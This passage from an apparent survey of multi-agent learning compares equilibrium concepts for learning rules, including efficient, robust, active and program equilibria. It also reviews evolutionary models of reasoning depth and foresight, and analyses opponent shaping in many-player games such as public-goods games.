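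This comparison covers every alternative rule, however sophisticated. Against grim trigger, a rule either cooperates in every round and earns the same, or defects at some point and earns no more from then on than it would have by cooperating. But an owner could switch to unconditional cooperation without earning less, and the rival couldn't detect the switch from play. The rival's owner would then gain by switching to defection, so the equilibrium depends on threats that are never carried out.

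### Learning algorithms that no designer would replace

The agents' designers know the payoffs in this example. *Efficient learning equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a stricter equilibrium for agents that start without knowing which game they are playing, and whose designers have no probabilities for the possible games. Two algorithms form a learning equilibrium if, in every game in a given class, neither designer could raise its agent's long-run average payoff by switching algorithms.

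An efficient learning equilibrium adds two conditions on speed. Each agent's payoff must soon be close to what it would get in some Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, and an agent that deviates must soon stop gaining from it. "Soon" means within a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the number of actions and the precision required.

Brafman and Tennenholtz proved that such an equilibrium exists by constructing one. If each agent has k actions, the two agents first try every combination, which takes k² rounds. Both then know the payoffs, so they compute a Nash equilibrium of the one-round game and play it. If one agent deviates, the other punishes it by holding its payoff to roughly what it could guarantee itself anyway. An agent might deviate during the opening rounds, before the other knows the payoffs, so the proof also needs a way for the punisher to learn how to punish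 while it is already punishing.

The construction works for every game if each agent sees the other's actions and payoffs. If an agent sees the other's actions but only its own payoffs, an efficient learning equilibrium doesn't always exist. According to the earlier version of the paper, *Efficient Learning Equilibrium* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002), one does exist when the agents' interests coincide. Agents with rival owners are more likely to be in the difficult case, where payoffs are hidden and interests conflict.

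Efficiency here refers to speed, not the quality of the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma, the constructed algorithms try the four combinations of actions and then defect forever, because mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of a single round. They satisfy every condition and earn −2 each. Brafman and Tennenholtz also prove that a second version exists, which maximises the sum of the payoffs and so would have the agents cooperate.

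### Equilibria that survive mistakes

Learning agents explore and sometimes misread what they see. *Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) requires that the algorithms still form a learning equilibrium after the agents have played arbitrarily for any finite number of opening rounds.

In one example, two players alternate between two actions and earn 1 and 5 in turn. If the pattern breaks, both switch permanently to a third action. Neither player can gain by deviating, so this is a learning equilibrium, but it is not robust. If both play the third action by mistake in the opening round, their rules keep them playing it and earning 0, even though in one of the possible games one player could earn 1 per round by doing something else.

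Tit-for-tat fails the same test in the prisoner's dilemma. After one mistaken defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average −1.5 each per round. The player whose turn it is to retaliate would do better by cooperating, which would restore −1 per round. Grim trigger passes, because defecting is the best reply to an opponent that will defect forever. But two grim-trigger players never cooperate again after a single mistake, so a rule can be robust in this sense without handling mistakes well.

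Ashlagi and colleagues apply the idea to a repeated auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Bidders see only the winning bid and how many bidders made it. Each bids one more than the highest rival bid it remembers, up to a limit of one less than the item is worth to it. A bidder that remembers only its own wins lowers its bid by one. If the item is worth 7 to one bidder and 5 to another, the bids climb together until the first bidder wins at 5, for a profit of 2.

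Whether this algorithm is in equilibrium with itself depends on its memory. If bidders remember only the previous round, the second bidder can repeatedly bid 1, 1, 3. The first bidder lowers its bid after each win, so the second wins every third round and earns an average of ⅔ per round instead of nothing. If bidders remember everything, this strategy fails, but mistakes have permanent effects. If a rival who values the item at 3 once bids 5 by accident, the first bidder offers 6 from then on, even though 3 would win.

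The solution is a memory that keeps growing but eventually drops every early round, such as one covering the most recent half of the history. Ashlagi and colleagues prove that bidders with such a memory are in a robust learning equilibrium, even if the auctioneer's reports are wrong for a while.

### Regret and the owners' choice

Brown and colleagues give each of two agents its own list of substitutions to consider in hindsight. The record of all the action pairs the agents have played is an equilibrium if no substitution on either agent's list would have raised that agent's average payoff. If both lists contain every swap of one action for another, the result is a correlated equilibrium, Robert Aumann's generalisation of Nash equilibrium in which the players' actions may be linked. If one list is empty and the other contains every swap, the best equilibrium payoff for the agent with the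 empty list is its Stackelberg value, which is what it could earn as a leader.

These equilibria always exist for the usual lists. When two agents use algorithms with no regret about the substitutions on their lists, their average play approaches the corresponding set of equilibria. But the regret calculation changes one agent's actions while keeping the other's recorded actions fixed. After a long run of mutual cooperation, each of two tit-for-tat players would find that defecting would have earned 0 per round instead of −1, because the calculation omits the retaliation that would have followed. Regret therefore has the same limitation as Nash equilibrium, and agents that eliminate regret in the single-round prisoner's dilemma learn to defect.

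Brown and colleagues then ask whether the owners would keep such algorithms, in a version of the learning-rule game where both announce an algorithm before play. Their answer for algorithms with no swap regret is exact, apart from games with certain kinds of ties. Some pair of these algorithms is in approximate equilibrium only if a correlated equilibrium gives both players their Stackelberg values at once. Every pair is in equilibrium only if all correlated equilibria do so. (In both cases the converse holds too, and "approximate" means that the total gain from switching grows more slowly than the number of rounds.)

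The condition is easy to apply to the games in this literature:

| Game | Stackelberg value for each player | Can both get it at once? | Would owners keep no-swap-regret learners? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, single round | −2 | Yes, by both defecting | Yes |
| Chicken, Hutter's payoffs | 40 | No, payoffs never sum to more than 60 | No, at least one would switch |
| Matching pennies | 0 | Yes, by playing at random | Yes |

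In the prisoner's dilemma, the learners are stable because they defect whatever the leader does, so a leader can't improve on −2. In chicken, however, an owner can gain by submitting an agent that always goes straight.

The condition also explains why no-swap-regret learners are almost never stable in games without a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. After small random changes to the payoffs of such a game, they are stable with probability zero. The main exception is zero-sum games such as matching pennies. Having a pure equilibrium does not guarantee stability, since Chicken has two and the learners are still not stable in it.

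Brown and colleagues also show that, in some games, a player facing a no-swap-regret learner never does worse by switching to an algorithm with a weaker regret guarantee, and may do better.

### Letting the update rule vary

Kim, Riemer and colleagues (2022), in *Influencing Long-Term Behavior in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, include the learning rule in their definition of equilibrium. Each agent has a policy and an update function, which turns the current policy and the latest experience into the next policy. An active equilibrium is a set of policies and update functions in which no agent can raise its long-run average payoff by changing its policy, its update function or both.

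Kim and colleagues prove that, for given update functions, agents end up with the same long-run pattern of play wherever they start, provided that noise lets every agent move between all its possible policies and fades over time. This result does not make the update functions themselves unique, so two different pairs can still both be in equilibrium.

It is easy to show that a repeated matrix game has an active equilibrium, as long as not updating is a permitted update function. Two agents that play a Nash equilibrium of one round and never change are in active equilibrium, because a player cannot gain by varying its strategy against a fixed one. Two agents that always defect are an example.

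This matters for the argument in *Game-Theoretical Perspectives on Active Equilibria* (Kim, Riemer and colleagues, 2022) that active equilibrium is the better concept for learning agents. The paper shows that some active equilibria are better than any Nash equilibrium with fixed policies. In the prisoner's dilemma, an update function that copies the other agent's last action amounts to tit-for-tat and sustains cooperation. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. Going together gives 2 to the person who prefers that concert and 1 to the other, so update functions that alternate between the concerts give each person 1.5 on average. But the paper also claims that the worst active equilibrium is as good as the best equilibrium of other kinds, which can't be right if permanent defection is an active equilibrium.

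Their prisoner's dilemma example also has a fixed number of rounds. An agent that can count rounds would gain 1 by defecting in the final round, when the other agent can no longer retaliate, and by backward induction the agents would then defect in the earlier rounds too. Tit-for-tat therefore needs either an open-ended game or a ban on update functions that keep count. Kim and colleagues leave out the infinitely repeated game because it has infinitely many Nash equilibria, but it is the natural comparison. An update function that reacts to the previous round is a strategy for the repeated game, so much of the advantage comes from comparing strategies with memory to strategies without it.

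The definition allows an agent to optimise its own update function, but the practical method, FURTHER, only learns a fixed policy for its agent while predicting how the others will update. In Bach or Stravinsky, it faced a Q-learner that initially favoured the other concert. FURTHER kept choosing its own favourite, earning nothing until the Q-learner switched and 2 per round afterwards. A similar method that discounted future payoffs often ended up earning 1 per round. FURTHER also won 60.6% of simulated robot sumo bouts against that method. Both results show effective shaping, but neither experiment tested whether the opponent could have done better with a different update function.

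### Optimal by one's own estimates

All these definitions ask whether a change would really pay. İşeri and Bayraktar (2026), in *The Learning Approach to Games*, replace the real payoff with the player's own estimate of it. Their players estimate how the game will unfold, how others will respond and what each situation is worth, and keep revising these estimates. A joint behaviour is an uncertain equilibrium if it meets two conditions, whatever happened before:

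- In the long run, each player's policy is close to the best available according to its current estimates.
- The players' actual behaviour comes close to the joint behaviour infinitely often, with high probability.

İşeri and Bayraktar treat an equilibrium as a behaviour that keeps recurring, so play doesn't have to settle down, and a game may have several equilibria. They give the example of a rock-paper-scissors tournament with ten opponents. A player who chooses at random can't be exploited but is unlikely to win, so serious competitors keep trying to read and mislead each other. The paper constructs explicit examples of such equilibria for games with very large numbers of identical players.

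Of these concepts, this one best describes learners that never stop adapting, but it places few requirements on their beliefs. Two LOLA riders at rest in the Tandem game seem to meet both conditions. Each applies the force that is best if the other is about to yield, and neither changes it, although both forecasts are wrong. İşeri and Bayraktar discuss adding requirements such as consistency, which would exclude some cases like this. The embedded equilibrium of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues is stricter in one respect, because it evaluates each policy using the agents' actual similarity.

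### Programs that read each other

In 2004 Tennenholtz proposed another equilibrium concept, program equilibrium, for players who can see each other's rules before play. Each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and then picks an action. The two programs form an equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. Two players who submit it cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets −2 at best instead of −1. The punishment takes effect in the same round as the deviation, so the discount factor doesn't matter.

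The weakness is that the programs must match exactly. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that agents built for different purposes will naturally have different code. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that simulate each other instead, so that two programs that act the same get the same treatment. The ε-grounded fair bot belongs to this family. Against it, a program that cooperates with probability q in the prisoner's dilemma earns

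−2 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q

If ε is below ½, this is highest when q is 1, so two fair bots are in equilibrium. Other programs search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate.

Program equilibrium treats the people who submit the programs as the rational players. As Conitzer and Oesterheld note, it doesn't explain how an agent should learn or reason for itself.

### How the concepts apply to shapers

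| Concept | What may change | Does one exist? | Do learners reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient learning equilibrium | The whole algorithm | Yes if agents see each other's payoffs, otherwise not always | Quickly, if both run the prescribed algorithms |
| Robust learning equilibrium | The whole algorithm, even after early mistakes | Proved for repeated first-price auctions | Yes in those auctions |
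| Regret-based equilibrium | Actions, by substitution in hindsight | Yes for the usual lists | Yes, on average over time |
| Active equilibrium | The policy and the update function | Yes in repeated matrix games, if agents may stop updating | No general guarantee |
| Uncertain equilibrium | The policy, judged by the player's own estimates | Shown in examples | Yes by definition, since the behaviour must recur |
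| Program equilibrium | The whole program | Yes | Only if something finds the programs |

Uniqueness is missing from the table because none of these concepts guarantees it.

Two of these equilibrium concepts, active equilibrium and program equilibrium, relate directly to shapers. Kim and colleagues designed active equilibrium for agents that influence each other's learning, and they point out that LOLA pairs also arrive at tit-for-tat. This shared outcome doesn't prove that LOLA itself is in active equilibrium. Hutter's pairs of LOLA learners came close to the fair bot's policy without anyone programming it in, so shaping can lead to something like a program equilibrium. However, the agents reached a pair of policies, and their owners might still have preferred different learning rules.

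Learning equilibrium is the most relevant test for the owners, and LOLA appears to fail it. The definition allows a switch to any algorithm, so a single profitable switch rules out a candidate. In the prisoner's dilemma, the genetic-algorithm version of M-FOS did better against LOLA than a second LOLA agent did, although that comparison covers 100 episodes and the definition concerns the limit of endless play. Proving that some shaper passes would be much harder, especially for a whole class of games. The constructions that do pass rely on an agreed plan and a punishment for leaving it, rather than on predicting the other agent's gradient.

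### Too many equilibria

Agreed plans and punishments can support many outcomes besides full cooperation. Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma repeat a three-round cycle. Both cooperate for two rounds, and in the third player 1 defects while player 2 still cooperates. If either departs from the cycle, both defect forever. Player 1 averages −0.67 per round and player 2 averages −1.67. Player 2 is exploited every third round but still does better than the −2 it would get from permanent defection. For any discount factor above about 0.83, neither player gains by leaving the cycle, so the cycle is an equilibrium, just as full cooperation is. The same cycle with the roles reversed is also an equilibrium.

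Folk theorems for repeated games show that if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can support almost any payoffs possible in the game, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Program equilibrium has a folk theorem too. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Tennenholtz with showing that program equilibria can support any such payoffs from randomised play, even when the game has only one round.

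The existence of an equilibrium is therefore a weak reason to favor it. The same argument that shows cooperation is an equilibrium between learning rules also shows that regular exploitation is one. The designers need a way to arrive at the same equilibrium. If one submits an agent that enforces the cycle above and the other submits an agent that enforces its mirror image, each agent will detect a departure from its own plan, and both will defect permanently.

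Brown and colleagues show that little of this problem is technical. For any regret-based equilibrium, they construct two algorithms that reach it together. Each algorithm follows a schedule but switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm if the other deviates too often, so it keeps its regret guarantee against any opponent. The designers can also choose the equilibrium by a formula, such as highest total payoff, provided that one equilibrium scores higher than all others. But both designers must use the same formula, and in a game like chicken they may want different ones.

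Shapers settle on an equilibrium through training, without explicitly agreeing on one. Pairs of LOLA agents usually learn to reciprocate in the prisoner's dilemma, and competition between rules over many generations might favour some equilibria over others. There is less reason to expect training to settle on an equilibrium when each agent prefers a different one. Kim and colleagues trained FURTHER agents together in a game where both players preferred the same equilibrium, and the agents found it. In Bach or Stravinsky, a FURTHER agent got its preferred outcome by holding out until a Q-learner gave in. Two FURTHER agents with opposite preferences could each treat the other's refusal as temporary, and they would earn nothing while both held out.

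## Does evolution favour deeper strategic awareness?

We can't tell from the equilibrium concepts which learning rules will be common. Owners may copy rules that have earned well and drop those that have earned badly. If so, a rule spreads or dies out according to its payoff against the rules already in use, much as a trait does under natural selection, and nobody has to work out an equilibrium. Economists have used such models to study whether players who reason deeply about others displace players who don't.

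The usual test is evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973. Write u(a, b) for the payoff of type a when it meets type b. Type a is evolutionarily stable if every other type b meets one of these conditions:

- u(b, a) < u(a, a), so b does worse against the residents than they do against each other.
- u(b, a) = u(a, a) and u(b, b) < u(a, b), so b does equally well against the residents but worse against its own kind.

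A learning rule is evolutionarily stable if any small group of newcomers using a different rule earns less than the residents and shrinks. Many models also track each type's share of the population over time with the replicator dynamics, in which the share grows at a rate equal to the type's payoff minus the population average. Among the three rules in Foerster and colleagues' 2017 table, LOLA is evolutionarily stable, because naive and second-order learners both earn less against it than it earns against itself.

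### Reasoning in levels

Most of the models measure depth with one of two schemes that economists devised to explain how people play unfamiliar games. In the level-k model, a level-0 player picks an action at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, a player knows the relative proportions of all the levels below its own and chooses the best reply to that mixture. Players in both models, like LOLA agents of every order, believe that everyone else reasons less deeply than they do.

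The traveller's dilemma shows the difference between levels. Two players each claim a whole number from 2 to 200. If the claims match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. A level-1 player claims 196, a level-2 player claims 195, and each further level goes one lower. In the only equilibrium, both players claim 2, which a player reaches at level 195. But Mohlin (2009), in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions*, cites estimates that most people reason at level 1 or 2 and that level 3 and above is very rare.

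### Being right without being smart

Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, hoped to find an evolutionary basis for game theory's assumption that players are extremely intelligent. His population includes "dumb" players, who each always play the same strategy, and smart players of increasing rank. First-rank players know how common each dumb type is and play only strategies that could be a best reply given that knowledge. Second-rank players also know what first-rank players do, and so on. Players meet at random to play one fixed game, and types that earn more multiply faster.

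Suppose that repeatedly eliminating strategies that are never a best reply leaves only one strategy. Dumb players who happen to have that strategy survive, because the smart players all end up choosing it too and earn no more from it. The other dumb players die out. Stahl proved more generally that no rank has a lasting advantage if play settles down. If there is a highest rank, dumb players never disappear, even when play keeps fluctuating.

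These results assume that maintaining intelligence carries no fitness penalty. If the penalty keeps rising with rank, the highest ranks die out. Once play has settled, even a tiny penalty makes the lucky dumb players fitter than all the smart ones.

The weak point of this argument is that it assumes a single fixed game, where a simple player needs to be lucky only once. Stahl replied that simple players could inherit a separate response to each game. With ten games and two strategies in each, there would be 1,024 such types, including one with the right response to every game. This reply is less convincing when the number of possible games is very large.

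### Games that reward depth and games that don't

In Mohlin's model, players use the cognitive hierarchy and can't change their level to suit the game. He worked out how the levels fare in different classes of game, first when players can't see each other's level and then when a deeper reasoner can recognise a shallower one.

| Type of game | Levels hidden | Deeper players recognise shallower ones |
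|---|---|---|
| Coordination, such as the stag hunt | All levels above 0 do equally well | The same |
| Chicken and similar games | Different levels coexist | Different levels coexist |
| Outguessing, such as the traveller's dilemma | Only the deepest levels survive | Shallower levels can survive alongside deeper ones |

In a coordination game, a level-1 player picks the best reply to random play. The best reply to that action is the same action, so players at higher levels choose it too. In chicken, players who reason at the same level make the same choice, and anyone who does the opposite earns more, so no level can take over completely.

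The traveller's dilemma rewards being slightly more cunning than one's opponent, so if deeper reasoning helps in any game, it should help in this one. It does when levels are hidden, but when they are visible, deep reasoners do badly against each other. In a small version with claims from 0 to 7 and a bonus or penalty of 1.5, a level-1 player claims 4. A level-3 player who recognises it claims 3 and gets 4.5, which leaves the level-1 player with 1.5. But Mohlin assumes that two players of the same level recognise each other as equals and play the equilibrium, so two level-3 players both claim 0 and earn nothing. In a population consisting almost entirely of level-3 players, a level-1 newcomer therefore does better than the residents. Its visible limitation commits it to a moderate claim, and deeper reasoners do best by claiming only slightly less. Mohlin got similar results with two other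 assumptions about how equals play.

Deep reasoning can also fail when levels are hidden, as in this game of his:

| Own action | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A level-1 player expects random opponents, so it chooses B, which earns the most against them (8/3 on average). A level-2 player also chooses B if more than 90% of the opponents it considers are random, and it never considers others of its own level. But B earns 0 against B, while a random player earns 5/3 against B. Selection can therefore settle on a population in which 15 out of every 19 players choose at random. Level-1 and level-2 players do well while they are rare but earn less as they become more common, because each assumes that no one else thinks as far ahead as it does.

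The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), uses the level-k model and also finds that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions. It extends the result to players who learn, where a level-k player applies k rounds of best replies to the average of past play. This is closer to LOLA's orders than the one-off choices are, but these players still don't try to change what anyone else learns.

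### One step ahead or three

In *Three steps ahead*, Heller (2015) asks why there has been no arms race in foresight, given that looking one step further than an opponent can be a large advantage and takes little extra effort in simple games. His players repeat the prisoner's dilemma without knowing at the start when it will end. A player with foresight k learns the end date once k rounds remain. Before the game, each player has a probability p of learning the other's foresight.

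Heller's formula can subtract from a player's payoff for each level of foresight. Suppose, for example, that mutual cooperation gives each player 5, mutual defection gives each 1, a lone defector gets 6 and its partner 0, and p is ½. Each step of foresight beyond the first subtracts 0.05. In the stable population, everyone cooperates until the end is near. One-step players defect only in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two, and also in the round before that if they know they are facing another three-step player. The table shows total payoffs over the last three rounds, the only ones in which the two types behave differently.

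| | Against one-step | Against three-step |
|---|---|---|
| One-step player | 11 | 6 |
| Three-step player, after a cost of 0.1 | 11.9 | 4.9 |

Each type scores higher than the other when it is rare, so neither can take over. If a share m of the population looks three steps ahead and the rest look one step ahead, one-step players average 11 − 5m and three-step players average 11.9 − 7m. These are equal at m = 0.45, so the population settles at 55% one-step and 45% three-step players, with both types averaging 8.75.

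Other types would do worse in this population. A two-step player would average about 8.58 because three-step players defect early when they recognise it, a problem one-step players don't have. A four-step player would gain nothing from the extra step and would average 8.70 after the payoff deduction for it. Without any deduction for foresight, the two existing types would each make up half the population and average only 8.5. The deduction leaves everyone slightly better off here because it reduces the number of early defectors.

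This mixture is stable only under partial visibility, which in the example means p between about 0.28 and 0.8. Below that range, players recognise each other too rarely for short foresight to be a useful commitment. Above it, three-step players are usually recognised, so players gain by defecting even earlier, which favours still longer foresight. Heller finds that outside the range, no population that cooperates early on is stable, provided that the payoff from mutual cooperation is more than three times the payoff from mutual defection.

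A population that always defects is also stable, but not very robust in long games. If each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, reciprocators need to make up only a quarter of one percent of the population to start outperforming the defectors.

Heller expects similar results in other games where looking far ahead destroys value, such as the centipede game. In it, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a pot or let the pot grow. Reasoning backwards from the last turn leads the first player to end the game immediately. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues, 2024), limited reasoning spreads in this game, provided players sometimes make reasoning mistakes and the later gains are tempting enough. This imprecise reasoning evolves together with a tendency towards optimism.

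### When the games keep changing

*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2014) makes the best case for sophistication and addresses the weak point in Stahl's model. In the simplest version of its model, one player chooses between two branches, and a second player then chooses between two outcomes on that branch. The structure never changes, but each game draws its four outcomes at random from a pool, and new outcomes keep entering the pool. Players know how much they like each outcome, but not how much others do.

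A naive player can play a familiar game arbitrarily well, but in a new game it can rely only on its own payoffs. A sophisticated player watches what second movers choose, learns which outcomes they prefer, and applies that knowledge to new games.

The sophisticated player has an advantage because there are far fewer pairs of outcomes than games. A pool of 100 outcomes allows 100 million different games but contains only 4,950 pairs, and the second mover's preferences are comparisons between the two outcomes in a pair. Suppose the number of games played between one new outcome and the next is the square of the pool's size. By the time the pool reaches 100, at most 338,350 games have been played, so a naive first mover has met fewer than 0.4% of the possible games. Each new outcome then adds only about 100 pairs, and about 10,000 games are played before the next outcome arrives, so the sophisticated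 player has time to learn the second mover's preferences over the new pairs.

More generally, if the number of games per new outcome is the pool's size raised to the power α, the result holds for α between 1 and 3. Naive players then almost always face new games in the long run, while sophisticated players almost always know the relevant preferences. Those who also use that knowledge correctly take over the population, even if their sophistication slightly lowers their payoff in every game. No inherited rule can match them, because any rule fixed in advance gives the wrong choice in some share of the new games.

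The result depends on how quickly new outcomes arrive. If α is below 1, they arrive too quickly for anyone to learn preferences, and which type prevails depends on how each behaves by default. If α is above 3, naive players have usually seen the game before and may do as well as sophisticated ones, or better if sophistication itself reduces fitness.

The advantage extends to longer chains of inference. In a game with three movers, the first can learn the second's preferences because it knows that the second already understands the third's. Robalino and Robson find that the lower limit on α stays at 1 regardless of the number of movers, while the upper limit rises for players who move earlier. Longer chains therefore don't make it impossible to learn preferences at any given pace, but they do put naive players at a greater disadvantage.

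Simulations gave a similar result. In the tournaments reported in *Adaptive Behavior in Variable Games Requires Theory of Mind*, agents that inferred others' beliefs and desires had a clear advantage when the game varied, while fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat did very badly. Sophistication may also be less demanding than the simpler alternatives when games change. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that one sophisticated strategy that works across many situations can be less demanding overall than a separate simple strategy for each. Robalino and Robson make a similar point about memory, since their naive players have to remember whole games, while their sophisticated players have to remember only pairwise preferences.

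### Deception

Players in Robalino and Robson's model have no reason to hide their preferences. Each belongs to a large population and meets new partners at random, so a single misleading choice has no effect on what others learn. If there were only one player in each role, a player could gain by misleading the others.

In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2017) let the ability to deceive evolve along with players' preferences. In the later version of the model, greater cognitive sophistication directly lowers a player's fitness but lets it deceive less sophisticated opponents about its preferences and intentions in some matches. In the remaining matches, players see each other's preferences.

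Heller and Mohlin find that an outcome in which everyone plays the same fixed action is stable, with minor exceptions, only if it is a Nash equilibrium and wastes none of the available payoff. Everyone then has the same ability to deceive, so nobody can outwit anyone else. They also find mixed outcomes that aren't Nash equilibria, where players of different abilities coexist. An ability to deceive that takes resources to maintain therefore survives as an advantage over others only where the population stays diverse.

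### Firms that inherit their beliefs

Selection can also act on what agents believe about their rivals. In the earlier discussion of conjectural variations, each firm believed its rival would cut output by r for every extra unit the firm made. Now suppose firms inherit r, adjust their outputs to each other until neither wants to change, and multiply according to their actual profits.

Take a market where the price is 12 minus total output and making q units costs q²/4. A firm with conjecture r produces

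q₁ = (12 − q₂)/(2.5 − r)

A rival with conjecture r therefore cuts its output by 1/(2.5 − r) for each extra unit its opponent produces. The conjecture is consistent when this rate equals r, which happens at r = ½. The table compares this conjecture with the belief that the rival won't respond at all (r = 0).

| Own conjecture | Rival has r = 0 | Rival has r = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | 14.7 | 11.3 |
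| r = ½ | 15.2 | 12.0 |

A firm with the consistent conjecture earns more in both columns. The conjecture is also evolutionarily stable against every other value of r, because a firm facing a rival with r = ½ earns most by producing 4, and only r = ½ leads it to do so. Each firm benefits from understanding its rival better, but all firms would earn more if nobody expected a response.

(In the market with a constant unit cost from the earlier section, selection pushes r towards 1, where profits vanish. That end point isn't evolutionarily stable, since firms there earn nothing whatever they believe, and newcomers with a lower r would do better among themselves.)

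The result depends on rivals being able to respond. If each firm has to fix its output before meeting a random rival, a newcomer with r = 0 earns 12.8 in a population where everyone else has r = ½ and earns 12. The newcomer's belief is correct here because a rival whose output is already fixed won't react. Selection favours accurate beliefs in both versions of the market, but it favours firms that try to influence their rivals only when those rivals can respond.

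### From reasoners to learning agents

If owners copy whichever rule earns most, the same calculations apply to the 2026 tournament of learning rules by Lee and colleagues. In chicken, as in Mohlin's model, a population of SHAPER agents and naive learners would keep both types, because each is the best reply to the other. In the Coin Game, selection would favour SHAPER in any mixture, even though SHAPER agents do badly against each other. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, DUOS would resist invasion by the other eight rules.

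The older models apply best to learning agents where they treat a learning rule as a fixed type with a known payoff against each rival. The effort of deeper reasoning matters in both settings, since a designer who gains nothing from a higher order of LOLA has no reason to use the extra computation. Visibility may matter more for artificial agents than for people, because an agent's owner might publish its code or a rival might infer its rule from how it responds. In Heller's model, making types easier to recognise protects the shallower players up to a point, beyond which it sets off the race for longer foresight.

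These models apply less well to shaping. Stahl's and Mohlin's players reply to what others do, and Robalino and Robson's players learn what others want, but none acts to change what another player will learn. A deeper reasoner in these models also computes an exact best reply to the types below it, whereas a higher-order LOLA agent takes only a gradient step. The models' results about depth of reasoning may therefore not hold for orders of learning awareness.

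Natural selection also acts on types that are already formed, whereas the mix of opponents affects what a learning agent becomes. In the populations that Meulemans and colleagues trained, naive learners helped produce cooperation, but the shapers extorted the naive learners. If owners replaced naive learners because they earned less, the shapers already trained might keep cooperating. But new shapers trained only against other shapers of the same kind would lack the naive partners that had made cooperation worth learning.

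## What changes when many learners shape at once?

Evolutionary models cover large populations, but in most of them members interact in pairs. In problems such as overfishing, each agent affects all the others at once, and a shaper in a group of n has n − 1 other learners to influence.

### One shaping term for each co-player

A LOLA agent in a group climbs the slope of V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂, …, θₙ + Δθₙ), where each Δθⱼ is the step that a naive agent j would take. To first order in α, the shaping part of its update becomes

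α Σⱼ (∇₁∇ⱼVⱼ) ∇ⱼV₁

where the sum runs over the n − 1 other agents. Each term is the two-player shaping part for one of them.

The others also influence each other. If agent 2 is a shaper too, its step contains a term for every agent it tries to steer, including agents 1 and 3. A LOLA agent leaves these terms out because it assumes all the others are naive. An order-2 agent has to differentiate through n − 1 such steps, each with n − 1 shaping terms, which makes 81 terms in a group of ten. Each further order multiplies the number of terms by n − 1.

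Whether the total pull grows or shrinks with the size of the group depends on the game. Suppose n riders share the tandem, and each has the payoff −(sum of all forces)² + 2 × (own force). Every push affects every rider in full, so each additional rider gives a shaper one more target without weakening its influence on the others. At α = 0.1, two exact LOLA riders settle at a total force of 1.31, three at 2.11 and five at 21. Their average payoffs are −0.41, −3.05 and −433, compared with 0, −0.33 and −0.6 for naive riders in groups of the same sizes. Six LOLA riders never settle. In other games, each agent has less influence in a larger group, and shaping weakens.

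### Why a lone shaper gains less in a larger group

In a public-goods game, n players each contribute between 0 and 1 to a pool. The pool grows by a factor of r, which is more than 1 but less than n, and the players share it equally. A player who contributes one unit gives up that unit and gets back only r/n, so naive learners stop contributing, although everyone would gain if everyone contributed.

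If contributions are unconditional, LOLA can't change this. The return on a contribution is r/n whatever the others do, so agent 1 can't influence how anyone else learns, and LOLA's shaping term is zero. Shaping requires a repeated game and a strategy that responds to the others.

Let agent 1 contribute a fraction ρ of the others' average contribution, ignoring the one-round delay. If agent j now contributes one more unit, agent 1 adds ρ/(n − 1), and agent j gets back

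(r/n) × (1 + ρ/(n − 1))

When ρ is 1, this equals r/(n − 1), the return in an ordinary group with one fewer member. So a naive learner gains by contributing only if r is greater than n − 1.

Starting from ρ = 0, LOLA's shaping part totals αr²/n² across all co-players. Against this, agent 1 loses 1 − r/n on every unit it contributes in response. The table gives the figures for r = 1.6.

| Players | Return on a unit, no reciprocator | Return on a unit, one full reciprocator | Shaping part divided by α | Agent 1's loss per unit contributed |
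|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.84 |

One reciprocator is enough to make contributing profitable in a pair, but not in a group of three. The shaper's incentive to try is also less than half as large in a group of three as in a pair.

This creates a second free-rider problem. If agent 1 gets the others to contribute, everyone benefits, but only agent 1 bears the burden of reciprocating. Each potential shaper is therefore better off leaving the shaping to another agent, yet one shaper may achieve nothing alone. With k full reciprocators, each matching the average contribution of everyone else, a naive learner gets back r/(n − k) for each unit it contributes. At r = 1.6, a group of ten needs nine reciprocators before the tenth player gains by contributing.

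A shaper could make a stronger threat by contributing only if everyone else does. That would deter a defection from full cooperation in a group of any size, provided r is large enough for the loss of the shaper's contribution to matter. But if a naive learner surrounded by defectors contributed alone, the shaper would not respond, so the learner would have no reason to start contributing.

### Experiments with three to five players

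In *Leading the Pack*, Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023) tested shapers in groups of three, four and five. They used SHAPER, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. SHAPER is a simplified version of M-FOS that keeps its memory for a whole run of the meta-game, so it can track how its co-players change. In the group experiments, a run lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds each.

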